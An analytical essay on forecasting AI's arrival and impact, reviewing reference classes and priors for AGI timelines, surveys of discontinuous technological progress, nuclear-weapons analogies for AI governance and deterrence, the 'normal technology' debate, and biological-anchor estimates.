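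Events since 2008 have not settled who was right about sudden takeover, but they have gone against one of Hanson's other guesses. He expected people to create human-level machines by copying the brain in detail before they could program intelligence directly. The strongest AI systems today are neural networks trained on very large amounts of data, not brain copies or hand-written programs. Hanson based that guess on separate trends in computing and brain scanning, so the mistake doesn't count for or against his reference class of growth transitions.

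### What counts as an outside view?

Later, forecasters discussing AI used the term "outside view" much more loosely. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists the things he had heard people describe that way, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, adjusting for a suspected bias, and distrusting claims that sound like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines appears both on this list and on his list of things that people called inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class.

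Kokotajlo objects that people credit all the methods called "outside view" with the good record of one of them. For example, someone might notice that projects usually take longer than planned and add a few years to an AI forecast. That sounds like Kahneman's advice, but if the forecaster picks the number of years by intuition, the correction uses no data on past projects. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the method. One reviewer of his essay disagreed, arguing that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and that it is enough to ask what somebody means.

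Yudkowsky doubted that a change of vocabulary would help, because people could call their analogies "reference class forecasting." In his view, someone who picks five past events with the same outcome and argues that a sixth belongs with them doesn't have a reference class. Under his proposed test, a forecast is an analogy if the new case differs from the examples more than the examples differ from each other.

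This warning is useful, but the forecaster still has to choose which differences to measure. Hunting, farming and industry differ so much in technology that AI might not stand out on that measure. But human brains did all the thinking in all three, so AI stands out completely if the forecaster looks at what does the thinking.

Evidence from the Good Judgment Project also suggests that people can choose classes sensibly. Its forecasters could have put almost any political event in dozens of classes, and nobody told them which to use. Those who mentioned comparison classes were more accurate on average, which we wouldn't expect if the freedom to choose ruined the method. But most of their questions were about familiar kinds of events and were answered soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. A forecaster who chooses the wrong class for AI may not find out for decades.

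### Four classes for one forecast

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used several reference classes at once and showed how much each choice mattered. He wanted to estimate the chance that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

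He asked what a reasonable person would believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and each year heard only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. The answer is a *prior*, a probability to start from before considering more specific evidence.

The simplest way to calculate the chance of AGI is to treat each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, and then apply a rule by the mathematician Laplace. After n failures in a row, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20%.

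But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance, 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance that all 16 trials from 2021 to 2036 fail is then

(N + 63)/(N + 64) × (N + 64)/(N + 65) × … × (N + 78)/(N + 79) = (N + 63)/(N + 79)

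so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(N + 79). Everything depends on N, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes. The last column applies the formula to his estimates:

| Reference class | Starting chance per year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
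| Powerful technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter view | At most 9%, or 4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant. He listed 11 successes from science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, and lowered his cautious estimate because the list left out failures. The conjectures had the best data, but he thought they were the least like AGI. This problem is common, since the events people have counted carefully are often unlike the new case. Davidson called all four arguments "fairly weak" and said he had chosen the classes because he could get numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant.

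He settled on a starting chance of about 1/300, which gives 4% by 2036. Other choices moved the result further:

| What counts as a trial | Starting chance low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A fixed percentage increase in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A fixed percentage increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

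The lower rows give higher probabilities because Davidson expected research and computing power to grow quickly, which would fit many trials into a few years. The year 2000 is a possible starting point because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. Davidson weighted the versions by his own judgement and arrived at 8%, with plausible results from 1% to 18%.

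A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the framework, called the framework useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" of AGI would be. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. Under Laplace's rule, changing the trials from years to months raises the chance of success in the first decade from 91% to 99%. He avoided this problem by choosing a plausible chance of success over several decades, then working out the chance per trial that produces it. The length of a trial then barely affects the result, though it still matters whether trials are defined by time, work or computing power.

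Davidson's figures are now mainly of historical interest. Since he published them in March 2021, AI systems have learned to complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. His framework can't account for any of this. If we count 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, its central estimate for 2036 falls from 16/379 (4.2%) to 10/379 (2.6%). Someone who relied on it alone would have become more doubtful about AGI during six years of very fast progress.

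Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, listed this as a weakness, and intended readers to adjust the result. His prior may have been a sensible starting point in 2021. But the reference class was most useful when forecasters knew little about AI itself, and they now know much more.

### Counting sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) used a reference class to study how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead, a question close to the one that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky.

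The researchers collected 21 case studies, from bridges to chess programs, and found data on 38 related trends. For each trend, they measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a machine's performance had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600, and five years later a new design reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the previous rate, so the jump put the technology 95 years ahead of schedule. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years, and "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

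Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years (Grace, 2020). Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. The first non-stop transatlantic flight produced a large jump in the speed of passenger travel. But penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years in American syphilis deaths, and chess program ratings showed no jump of that size between 1984 and 2018.

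A stated rule lets readers see where the researchers still had choices. Records for the size of British warships contain many jumps if we expect steady exponential growth, but none of more than ten years if we fit a curve that steepens faster. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure still standing. The two trends differ because some taller structures had fallen down or lost height. Anyone who applies the survey to AI must also choose a measure, such as test scores, cost or economic value.

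AI Impacts also warns that it chose trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best a loose upper bound for technologies in general. The trends averaged about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which would mean roughly a 3% chance of one over thirty years. But some trends include centuries with very little data, which could make jumps look rarer than they are in modern technology.

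Yudkowsky could still object that human engineers produced all of these trends, and that AI might improve differently once it does the engineering. The survey can't settle this, because none of its 38 trends includes such a change. But a forecaster can use it to estimate roughly how unusual a sudden jump would be if AI develops like other technologies, and therefore how strong the evidence that AI is different should be.

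## What does the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons show?

Proposals for controlling the most dangerous kinds of AI seem to draw on nuclear history more than on any other source. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use this history to give advice about AI. These works usually justify the comparison by citing the same few similarities. Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, could transform the world, matter strategically to great powers, and could cause harm on a global scale.

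The paper also acknowledges differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software, while bombs need physical materials. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments took control of nuclear work early on. AI also advances faster and is harder to monitor, and people don't share a view of its dangers as they did after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945.

Most of the similarities explain why AI deserves attention, but they don't predict how anybody will respond to it. Some may even count against the forecast they are meant to support. For example, someone who expects states to agree on controls might list dual use as a similarity, although civilian uses make a technology harder to restrict.

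How different AI seems from nuclear weapons also depends on how it is described. AI is software, which makes it seem unlike uranium, but the strongest AI also needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which makes the two seem alike. Critics of international inspections tend to rely on the first description, and supporters on the second.

### Four lessons from wartime secrecy

Authors who use "the nuclear case" choose from decades of events, and even the years from 1938 to 1945 have produced several conflicting lessons.

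*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) emphasises Soviet spying. The United States guarded its bomb project closely, but Soviet spies still obtained thousands of pages about it. In March 1943 they learned that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, which probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Ord infers that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos, the main American bomb laboratory, would lose its key ideas to rivals within roughly two months to two years. Its lead would then be too short to leave safety research until the end.

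Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws a more hopeful lesson about secrecy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly. His colleagues had no published result to check his against, so they turned to heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their project. He concludes that AI companies can defend their secrets if they tighten security enough.

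Ord also mentions that Szilard stopped Fermi from publishing, so the two authors mostly agree about the facts. They differ over whether an AI company's rivals will be more like the Soviets or the Germans.

The essay *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany had decided by 1942 not to attempt an all-out bomb project. It argues for finding out whether a rival is racing before speeding up. If Germany had already given up, Fermi's secret may have mattered less than Aschenbrenner thinks, unless the mistake about graphite contributed to that decision. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) adds that secrecy failed to prevent an arms race, and that the bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to put far more resources into building a bomb. Its author thinks the physicist Niels Bohr was right to want more openness between countries.

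### Unequal plans and international inspectors

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the period shows radical controls on a very dangerous technology can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

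Hatz describes a forecast that Boudreaux and colleagues drew in 2025 from the same episode. They argue that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will likewise find an AI agreement unfair if it locks in one country's lead.

But nuclear history also includes an unequal agreement that succeeded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons while the other members promised never to acquire them, and almost every country eventually joined. Boudreaux and colleagues explain that the superpowers could agree on it because by then each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. That is plausible, but if so, unequal terms alone don't determine whether an agreement fails.

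The treaty's success was also hard to foresee. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara expected in the 1960s that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Of those eight, only China had tested one by then, though Israel had probably built some. If somebody with McNamara's information could be so far off, the outcome may have owed a lot to chance, and anyone who expects AI to follow the same course may be relying on similar luck.

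The story can also be told so that it seems to match AI almost perfectly. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes scientists warning the American government about a new technology and a plan for international control that the country's main rival blocks, before revealing that it isn't about a pause in AI development. In another version of the essay, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei is unsure which lessons matter most, but one suggestion is that a limited enforcement agency may be more feasible than a global monopoly.

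The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders proposed an AI counterpart in 2023, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a model. In response to Hassabis, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argued in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the comparison raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. Hatz lists other objections: the IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules, AI companies could move faster than an agency can respond, and software is much harder to track than uranium.

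One answer is to monitor chips. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that inspections of AI could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if governments focused on hardware and prepared the methods early. But Girish Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controls on computing hardware, note that chips don't give off radiation, so they are harder to detect than nuclear material. Someone could also copy a finished AI model and run it elsewhere, a risk that bombs don't pose.

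Other writers compare AI with nuclear power stations. They recommend requiring developers to show that their systems are safe enough, as reactor operators do, and requiring companies to report accidents and near misses. Hatz finds this part of the literature quite optimistic. Writers who start with reactors find working rules to adapt, rather than the warning they would find in the Baruch Plan.

### Mutual sabotage

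The most disputed nuclear analogy concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival gain total dominance by building it first. The others would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on its data centres. If every state expects this, it says, none will try to race ahead. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction" (MAD), in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

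In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made mutual assured destruction (MAD) effective. They judge that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks four and might lack the other three. For example, everybody can recognise a missile launch, but AI improves gradually, so it's unclear when a rival should act. A country might also not know who had attacked it, and its engineers could rebuild a wrecked data centre or move the work elsewhere.

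Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the parallel with MAD was only "pedagogical" and that their case depends on facts about AI. The largest data centres are hard to hide underground, for instance, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. They add that MAD relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival's project succeeded. It therefore wouldn't matter whether the victim could identify the attacker or strike back.

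If they are right, several of the seven differences are irrelevant, and a long list of differences can be as weak an argument as a long list of similarities. But states can't sabotage a project they haven't noticed, so at least one of the seven still matters. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its main objection.

Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest comparing MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison fits the idea of acting early much better than MAD does, but it is less reassuring because those efforts have included attacks, which MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

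In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argues that MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War. In his view, MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. He recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, draws on the Cold War too and recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient.

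Hendrycks and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They want AI projects to stay vulnerable, and cite the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences. The Cold War can support both views because the superpowers left their cities exposed but protected the weapons they kept for retaliation. Leaving a data centre exposed keeps the peace if it is like a city, but invites an attack if it is like a missile submarine. We can't determine which it is like from the similarities between AI and nuclear weapons.

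The four main arguments depend on different features:

| Episode | Features counted | Conclusion | The conclusion fails without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet spying, 1941–45 | A secret project, valuable ideas, determined rivals | Key ideas will leak within about two years | Insiders whom rivals can recruit or hack |
| The Baruch Plan, 1946 | A dangerous technology, a leading state, a plan for shared control | Rivals will reject terms that preserve the leader's advantage | A lead for the state that proposes the plan |
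| Cold War deterrence | Great-power rivalry, a decisive technology, mutual vulnerability | The threat of sabotage will stop bids for dominance | Projects that rivals can see and disable |
| The IAEA, from 1957 | Dual use, global danger, scarce physical inputs | Inspectors could enforce limits on AI | Inputs that inspectors can find and count |

The conclusion in each row depends mostly on one feature. If AI lacked that feature, the conclusion would fail even if AI shared every other feature with nuclear weapons.

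### Which of these claims can we check?

"Key ideas will leak within two years" is a forecast, whereas "an international agency should inspect data centres" is a proposal, which may be wise or unwise but doesn't predict anything. The proposal does rely on the forecast that inspectors would find most of the large computing sites. Governments could test that forecast with trial inspections before signing a treaty.

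The forecasts about leaks are the easiest to check because they have deadlines. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, so his deadline passed in mid-2026. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025, and its best models were still only months behind in late 2026.

This is what we would expect if secrets had leaked, but Chinese researchers could also have made the same discoveries themselves. That can happen quickly. Ord points out that after news of nuclear fission arrived in January 1939, three physicists independently realised within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. To test the forecast properly, we would need to know how Chinese researchers got each idea. Ord's practical conclusion holds up better, because a short lead leaves little time for safety research no matter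 how rivals catch up.

The forecast about the Baruch Plan can be checked only if someone specifies in advance which terms would count as unequal. Otherwise, any rejection can be cited as proof that the terms were unequal.

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. Its supporters wrote in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expect it to "become the default regime", but gave no date. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, saw little sign that the American or Chinese government was thinking this way. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly saw the competition as gradual. This counts only slightly against the forecast, because MAIM is supposed to apply when superintelligence seems close. Hendrycks and Khoja name one trigger, the start of fully autonomous AI research by a huge number of AI systems. They could make the forecast testable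 by saying how much autonomy would count and how soon afterwards they would expect rivals to threaten sabotage.

### Uses that need no close match

Hatz agrees that AI and nuclear weapons differ in important ways, but thinks critics are wrong to dismiss the comparison for that reason. In Hatz's view, most of the comparison's value comes from three uses that don't require close similarity.

First, nuclear history supplies concepts for describing AI competition. Strategists spent decades developing theories of deterrence, stability and arms races, and these can help even where AI competition works differently. For example, Eoghan Stafford and colleagues combined a model of nuclear rivalry with one of companies racing for a patent. They found that investing in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies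 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory, which strategists developed during the early nuclear era. In its simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it.

Second, the comparison supplies warnings. The Baruch Plan shows how a proposal can fail, and Soviet spying shows the danger of relying on secrecy. The differences between AI and nuclear weapons can be useful too. If inspections worked for uranium because it is a physical material, we can ask what inspectors of AI would look for instead. According to Hatz, researchers turned from software to chips because of this kind of reasoning.

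Third, the comparison makes bold proposals easier to discuss. In the 1940s Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, and American officials drew up a detailed plan for it. People who suggest an international monopoly on the most powerful computing hardware can point out that serious governments once considered something just as radical.

This is a good answer to the charge of overfitting when an analogy supplies concepts or bold proposals. A model's conclusions depend on its assumptions about AI, which we can examine without asking how much AI resembles a bomb. A bold proposal only has to be worth considering, just as the pharmacologist Schaumann's guess about meperidine only had to be worth testing. Borrowed ideas can still mislead by directing attention to the wrong things. For example, theories of deterrence are mostly about governments, but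 private companies build most AI. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends using Cold War ideas selectively, partly because states may not be able to tell how advanced their rivals' AI is.

The defence works less well for warnings. A warning such as "your rivals will reject this plan" is a forecast from a single case and needs the same evidence as any other forecast, whereas advice to consider whether rivals will think the plan is unfair is useful even if AI is nothing like nuclear weapons. Ord asks readers to treat the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", not as a map, but then uses it to forecast how soon secrets will leak.

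Hatz's review also can't show how often the comparison helps. It excluded works that made no recommendations about AI, so it would have missed anyone who studied nuclear history and found nothing to recommend. It describes what authors used the comparison for but doesn't test whether their advice was good.

Hatz notes that earlier studies often compared AI with the 1940s, when scientists were first raising the alarm, while recent ones more often compare it with later treaties and inspections. This change may be reasonable, since AI has developed quickly. But it also gives authors another free choice, because they can decide which year of the nuclear age the present most resembles.

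### Do eight comparisons tell us more than one?

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions. The entries are his own qualitative judgements, shortened here:

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
| Main motive | Military | Military | Military and economic |
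| Separating civilian from military work | Partly possible | Partly possible | Impossible |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Materials are observable | Difficult, though large computing sites are partly observable |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Yes | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for the best AI, lower for copying it |
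| Time available | Decades | Decades | Possibly less |

Dasdan concludes that AI will be harder to control than these weapons were, because it looks worse on most of the dimensions. The list is clear enough for readers to dispute individual entries, which is an advantage over a vague claim that AI is "like nuclear weapons". He labels the last entry a conjecture.

But some of the eight rows repeat the same information. The first three mostly record the same fact, that the same AI is valuable to both armies and businesses. That fact also explains part of the fourth, since inspectors would struggle to tell a military project from a civilian one. Dasdan considers the overlap between military and economic AI the most important barrier. A country that restricted military AI would also have to restrict AI in its economy, at great cost. This causal argument would be about as strong without the other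 rows.

The past cases also can't show which of the eight dimensions matter, because the outcome was much the same in each. Dasdan chose weapons on which states had achieved substantial, if imperfect, cooperation. The agreements covered weapons with moderate to very high barriers to entry and limited to high strategic value, some with inspections and some without. The rule "states always manage some cooperation" would fit all these cases without using any of the dimensions, and it would predict cooperation on AI.

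That rule is too simple to trust, but nothing in the table refutes it. Dasdan also discusses the war in Ukraine. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and in March 2026 its defence ministry opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI, partly to make drones more autonomous. The war shows how strong the pressure to use such weapons can be. But Russia and Ukraine had no agreement to limit drones, so, as Dasdan acknowledges, the war doesn't show whether such an agreement would have held.

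To learn which dimensions matter, a researcher would have to add weapons that states tried and failed to restrict. Aerial bombing is one candidate, since governments agreed to limit it at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 but bombed cities in both world wars. With enough successes and failures, the researcher could check whether barriers to entry or inspections made a difference, and perhaps drop most of the eight rows.

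## How have comparisons with past technologies and with evolution fared as AI forecasts?

Most lessons drawn from nuclear history don't include a date, which makes them hard to check as forecasts. Comparisons with electricity, brains and investment booms have produced more checkable forecasts, as long as we separate three questions: what AI systems can do (capability), how many people use them and how much (adoption), and how both affect output, productivity and jobs (economic effect).

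A forecast can be right about what AI will be able to do but wrong about how it will affect jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would "obviously" do better within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that projections show radiology growing for decades. He adds that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists have some identified ability that AI lacks. If so, Hinton was wrong about jobs even if he was roughly right about capability.

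### Electricity and "normal technology"

The talk summarised an essay of the same title by Narayanan and Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They regard AI as a powerful but normal technology, like electricity or the internet, and predict that it will take decades to transform the economy and society. A better AI model changes little until companies build products from it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only happen so fast, so faster progress in the laboratory doesn't remove the later delays.

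Their historical example is the electrification of factories. In an interview published by O'Reilly, Narayanan explains that steam-powered factories had one central power plant, and that owners gained little from early attempts to electrify them. They gained much more once they rearranged the factory around many small motors. The economic historian Paul David measured the delay. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. They took about forty years to reach half. Productivity growth then sped up sharply in the 1920s.

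This is a better argument than the invented one with seven matching features, because it depends on a single mechanism, which is that people have to reorganise their work before they gain much. But besides reaching users over existing networks, AI can help with research, which could weaken the mechanism. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole debate depends on whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. Such an AI could do much of the reorganising itself.

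Forecasters who accept the mechanism still have to choose which past technology to compare AI with. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised productivity only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Computing raised productivity much faster. The IMF article concludes that if AI follows computing, its effects will also arrive sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies. Steam, electricity and computing all served many industries, so forecasters can't use that feature to determine which one AI will follow.

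Measured by the share of firms using it, AI has spread far faster than motors did in factories, and a forecast that it would take thirty years to reach half of all firms would already be wrong. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in its data were paying for an AI product in September 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT launched. Those data come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI.

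A firm that pays for one chatbot counts as much in these figures as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI. David measured the share of factory power that came from motors, and the closest equivalent for AI is the share of work that people do with it. That share is still small. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a forty-hour week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American workers, found adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations used AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half did.

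AI adoption can look fast or slow depending on the measure. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, report that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 used AI by late 2024, which is faster adoption than that of personal computers or the internet at comparable stages. Narayanan also cites the 40%, but notes that people used AI for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity rises by 0.125–0.875%.

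Narayanan and Kapoor also report, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. They concede that instant access has removed one of the old delays and has probably made AI spread slightly faster.

The analogy with electricity has done best at forecasting AI's economic effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity growth so far. American productivity growth has picked up, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over three years.

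This is weak support for a forecast of "decades". The essay is less than two years old, and we would also see small effects in 2026 if large ones were about to begin. The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that 2027 would be much like 2025, but declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think human choices could lead to very different futures. That is reasonable, but it leaves few ways to show that the forecast is wrong.

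The authors have also become more explicit that recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, could be an exception to their thesis. In the 2025 guide they wrote that researchers were nowhere near achieving it and that it wouldn't remove the outside limits on AI anyway, but they conceded in a footnote that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement causes a break.

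By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and planned to measure progress towards self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. Because power stations never designed better power stations, the history of electricity doesn't help us estimate how likely AI self-improvement is.

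### A sharper prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict, in a claim that is easier to test, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They think forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward huge amounts of computation, and that good human teams already come close to the best accuracy the available information allows. This reasoning doesn't depend on the comparison with electricity.

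AI forecasters have since caught up. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who doubted a year earlier that language models were anywhere near the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close.

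According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI would pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Alexander believes this has happened, partly because founders of forecasting companies told him about their trading profits. The founders had an obvious interest in sharing their profits, and people whose bots lost money had less reason to tell him.

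A tie fits both predictions. Bots should soon be well ahead if the trend continues, but the scores should stay close if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit.

### Insects, brains and evolution

Comparisons with animals are mostly about capability. In *Mind Children*, a book from the late 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec judged that laboratory computers had about as much power as an insect's nervous system, and that the best machines also behaved rather like insects. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by about 2040. His comparison was based on computing power and a general impression of behaviour, and left out how people would turn extra computing power into intelligence.

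Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, took the comparison more literally. In the 1990s he tried to build machines that matched insects and then work up to humans. He judged progress largely by whether robots with several legs could walk and avoid obstacles. Today's strongest AI systems didn't come from that programme, and they solve hard maths problems without being able to walk.

"Insect-level" is also vague enough to fit machines from different periods. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that AI had reached roughly that level in the 1970s, when computers had about an insect's computing power, though he may not have meant it very seriously. In the late 2010s, people were saying that AI had only recently reached it. They inferred that if insect-level intelligence had arrived with insect-level computing power, human-level intelligence might arrive with human-level computing power.

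The resulting date depends heavily on when AI reached the insect stage. If a human brain has a million times the computing power of an insect's, and computing power doubles every eighteen months, human-level AI should arrive thirty years after insect-level AI, because a million is about twenty doublings. That means 2005 if machines matched insects in 1975, 2020 if in 1990, and 2048 if in 2018. Settling when machines matched insects requires deciding which of an insect's abilities count.

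Part of Bostrom's argument has held up well. He thought early AI had failed because its computers were far too weak, and that explanation doesn't depend on any particular machine resembling an insect.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was much more careful. Cotra estimated how much computation developers would need to train an AGI, using several quantities from biology as guides, including the computing power of the human brain and all the computation in the brains of all animals over the course of evolution. She weighted these estimates and projected when developers would be able to afford that much computation. Her comparison between AI and biology used the amount of computation and left out most other features, such as how brains are organised.

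Cotra's central estimate for AGI was in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander puts current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and calls hers twenty years too late. This compares her forecast with newer forecasts, not with an actual arrival date. But her model had given less than a 10% chance of AGI by the current median date.

Most of the error came from one number. Training an AI gets easier each year because developers have more computing power and because better algorithms use it more efficiently. Multiplying the two gives the growth in "effective compute". Alexander takes the later figures from the research group Epoch:

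| | Computing power, growth per year | Efficiency of algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | About 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 times |
| Epoch's later estimate | 3.6 times | 3.0 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is the 3.6 divided by the 1.3.)

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 16 months, or improved roughly 1.7 times a year. She then lowered the rate because she expected progress towards AGI to be slower than progress on a narrow test that many researchers were working on. Progress towards AGI turned out to be faster, and later research found that algorithms improve much more quickly on hard tasks, where people haven't yet made the easy improvements. Cotra had said that she spent less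 time on this part of the model than on any other.

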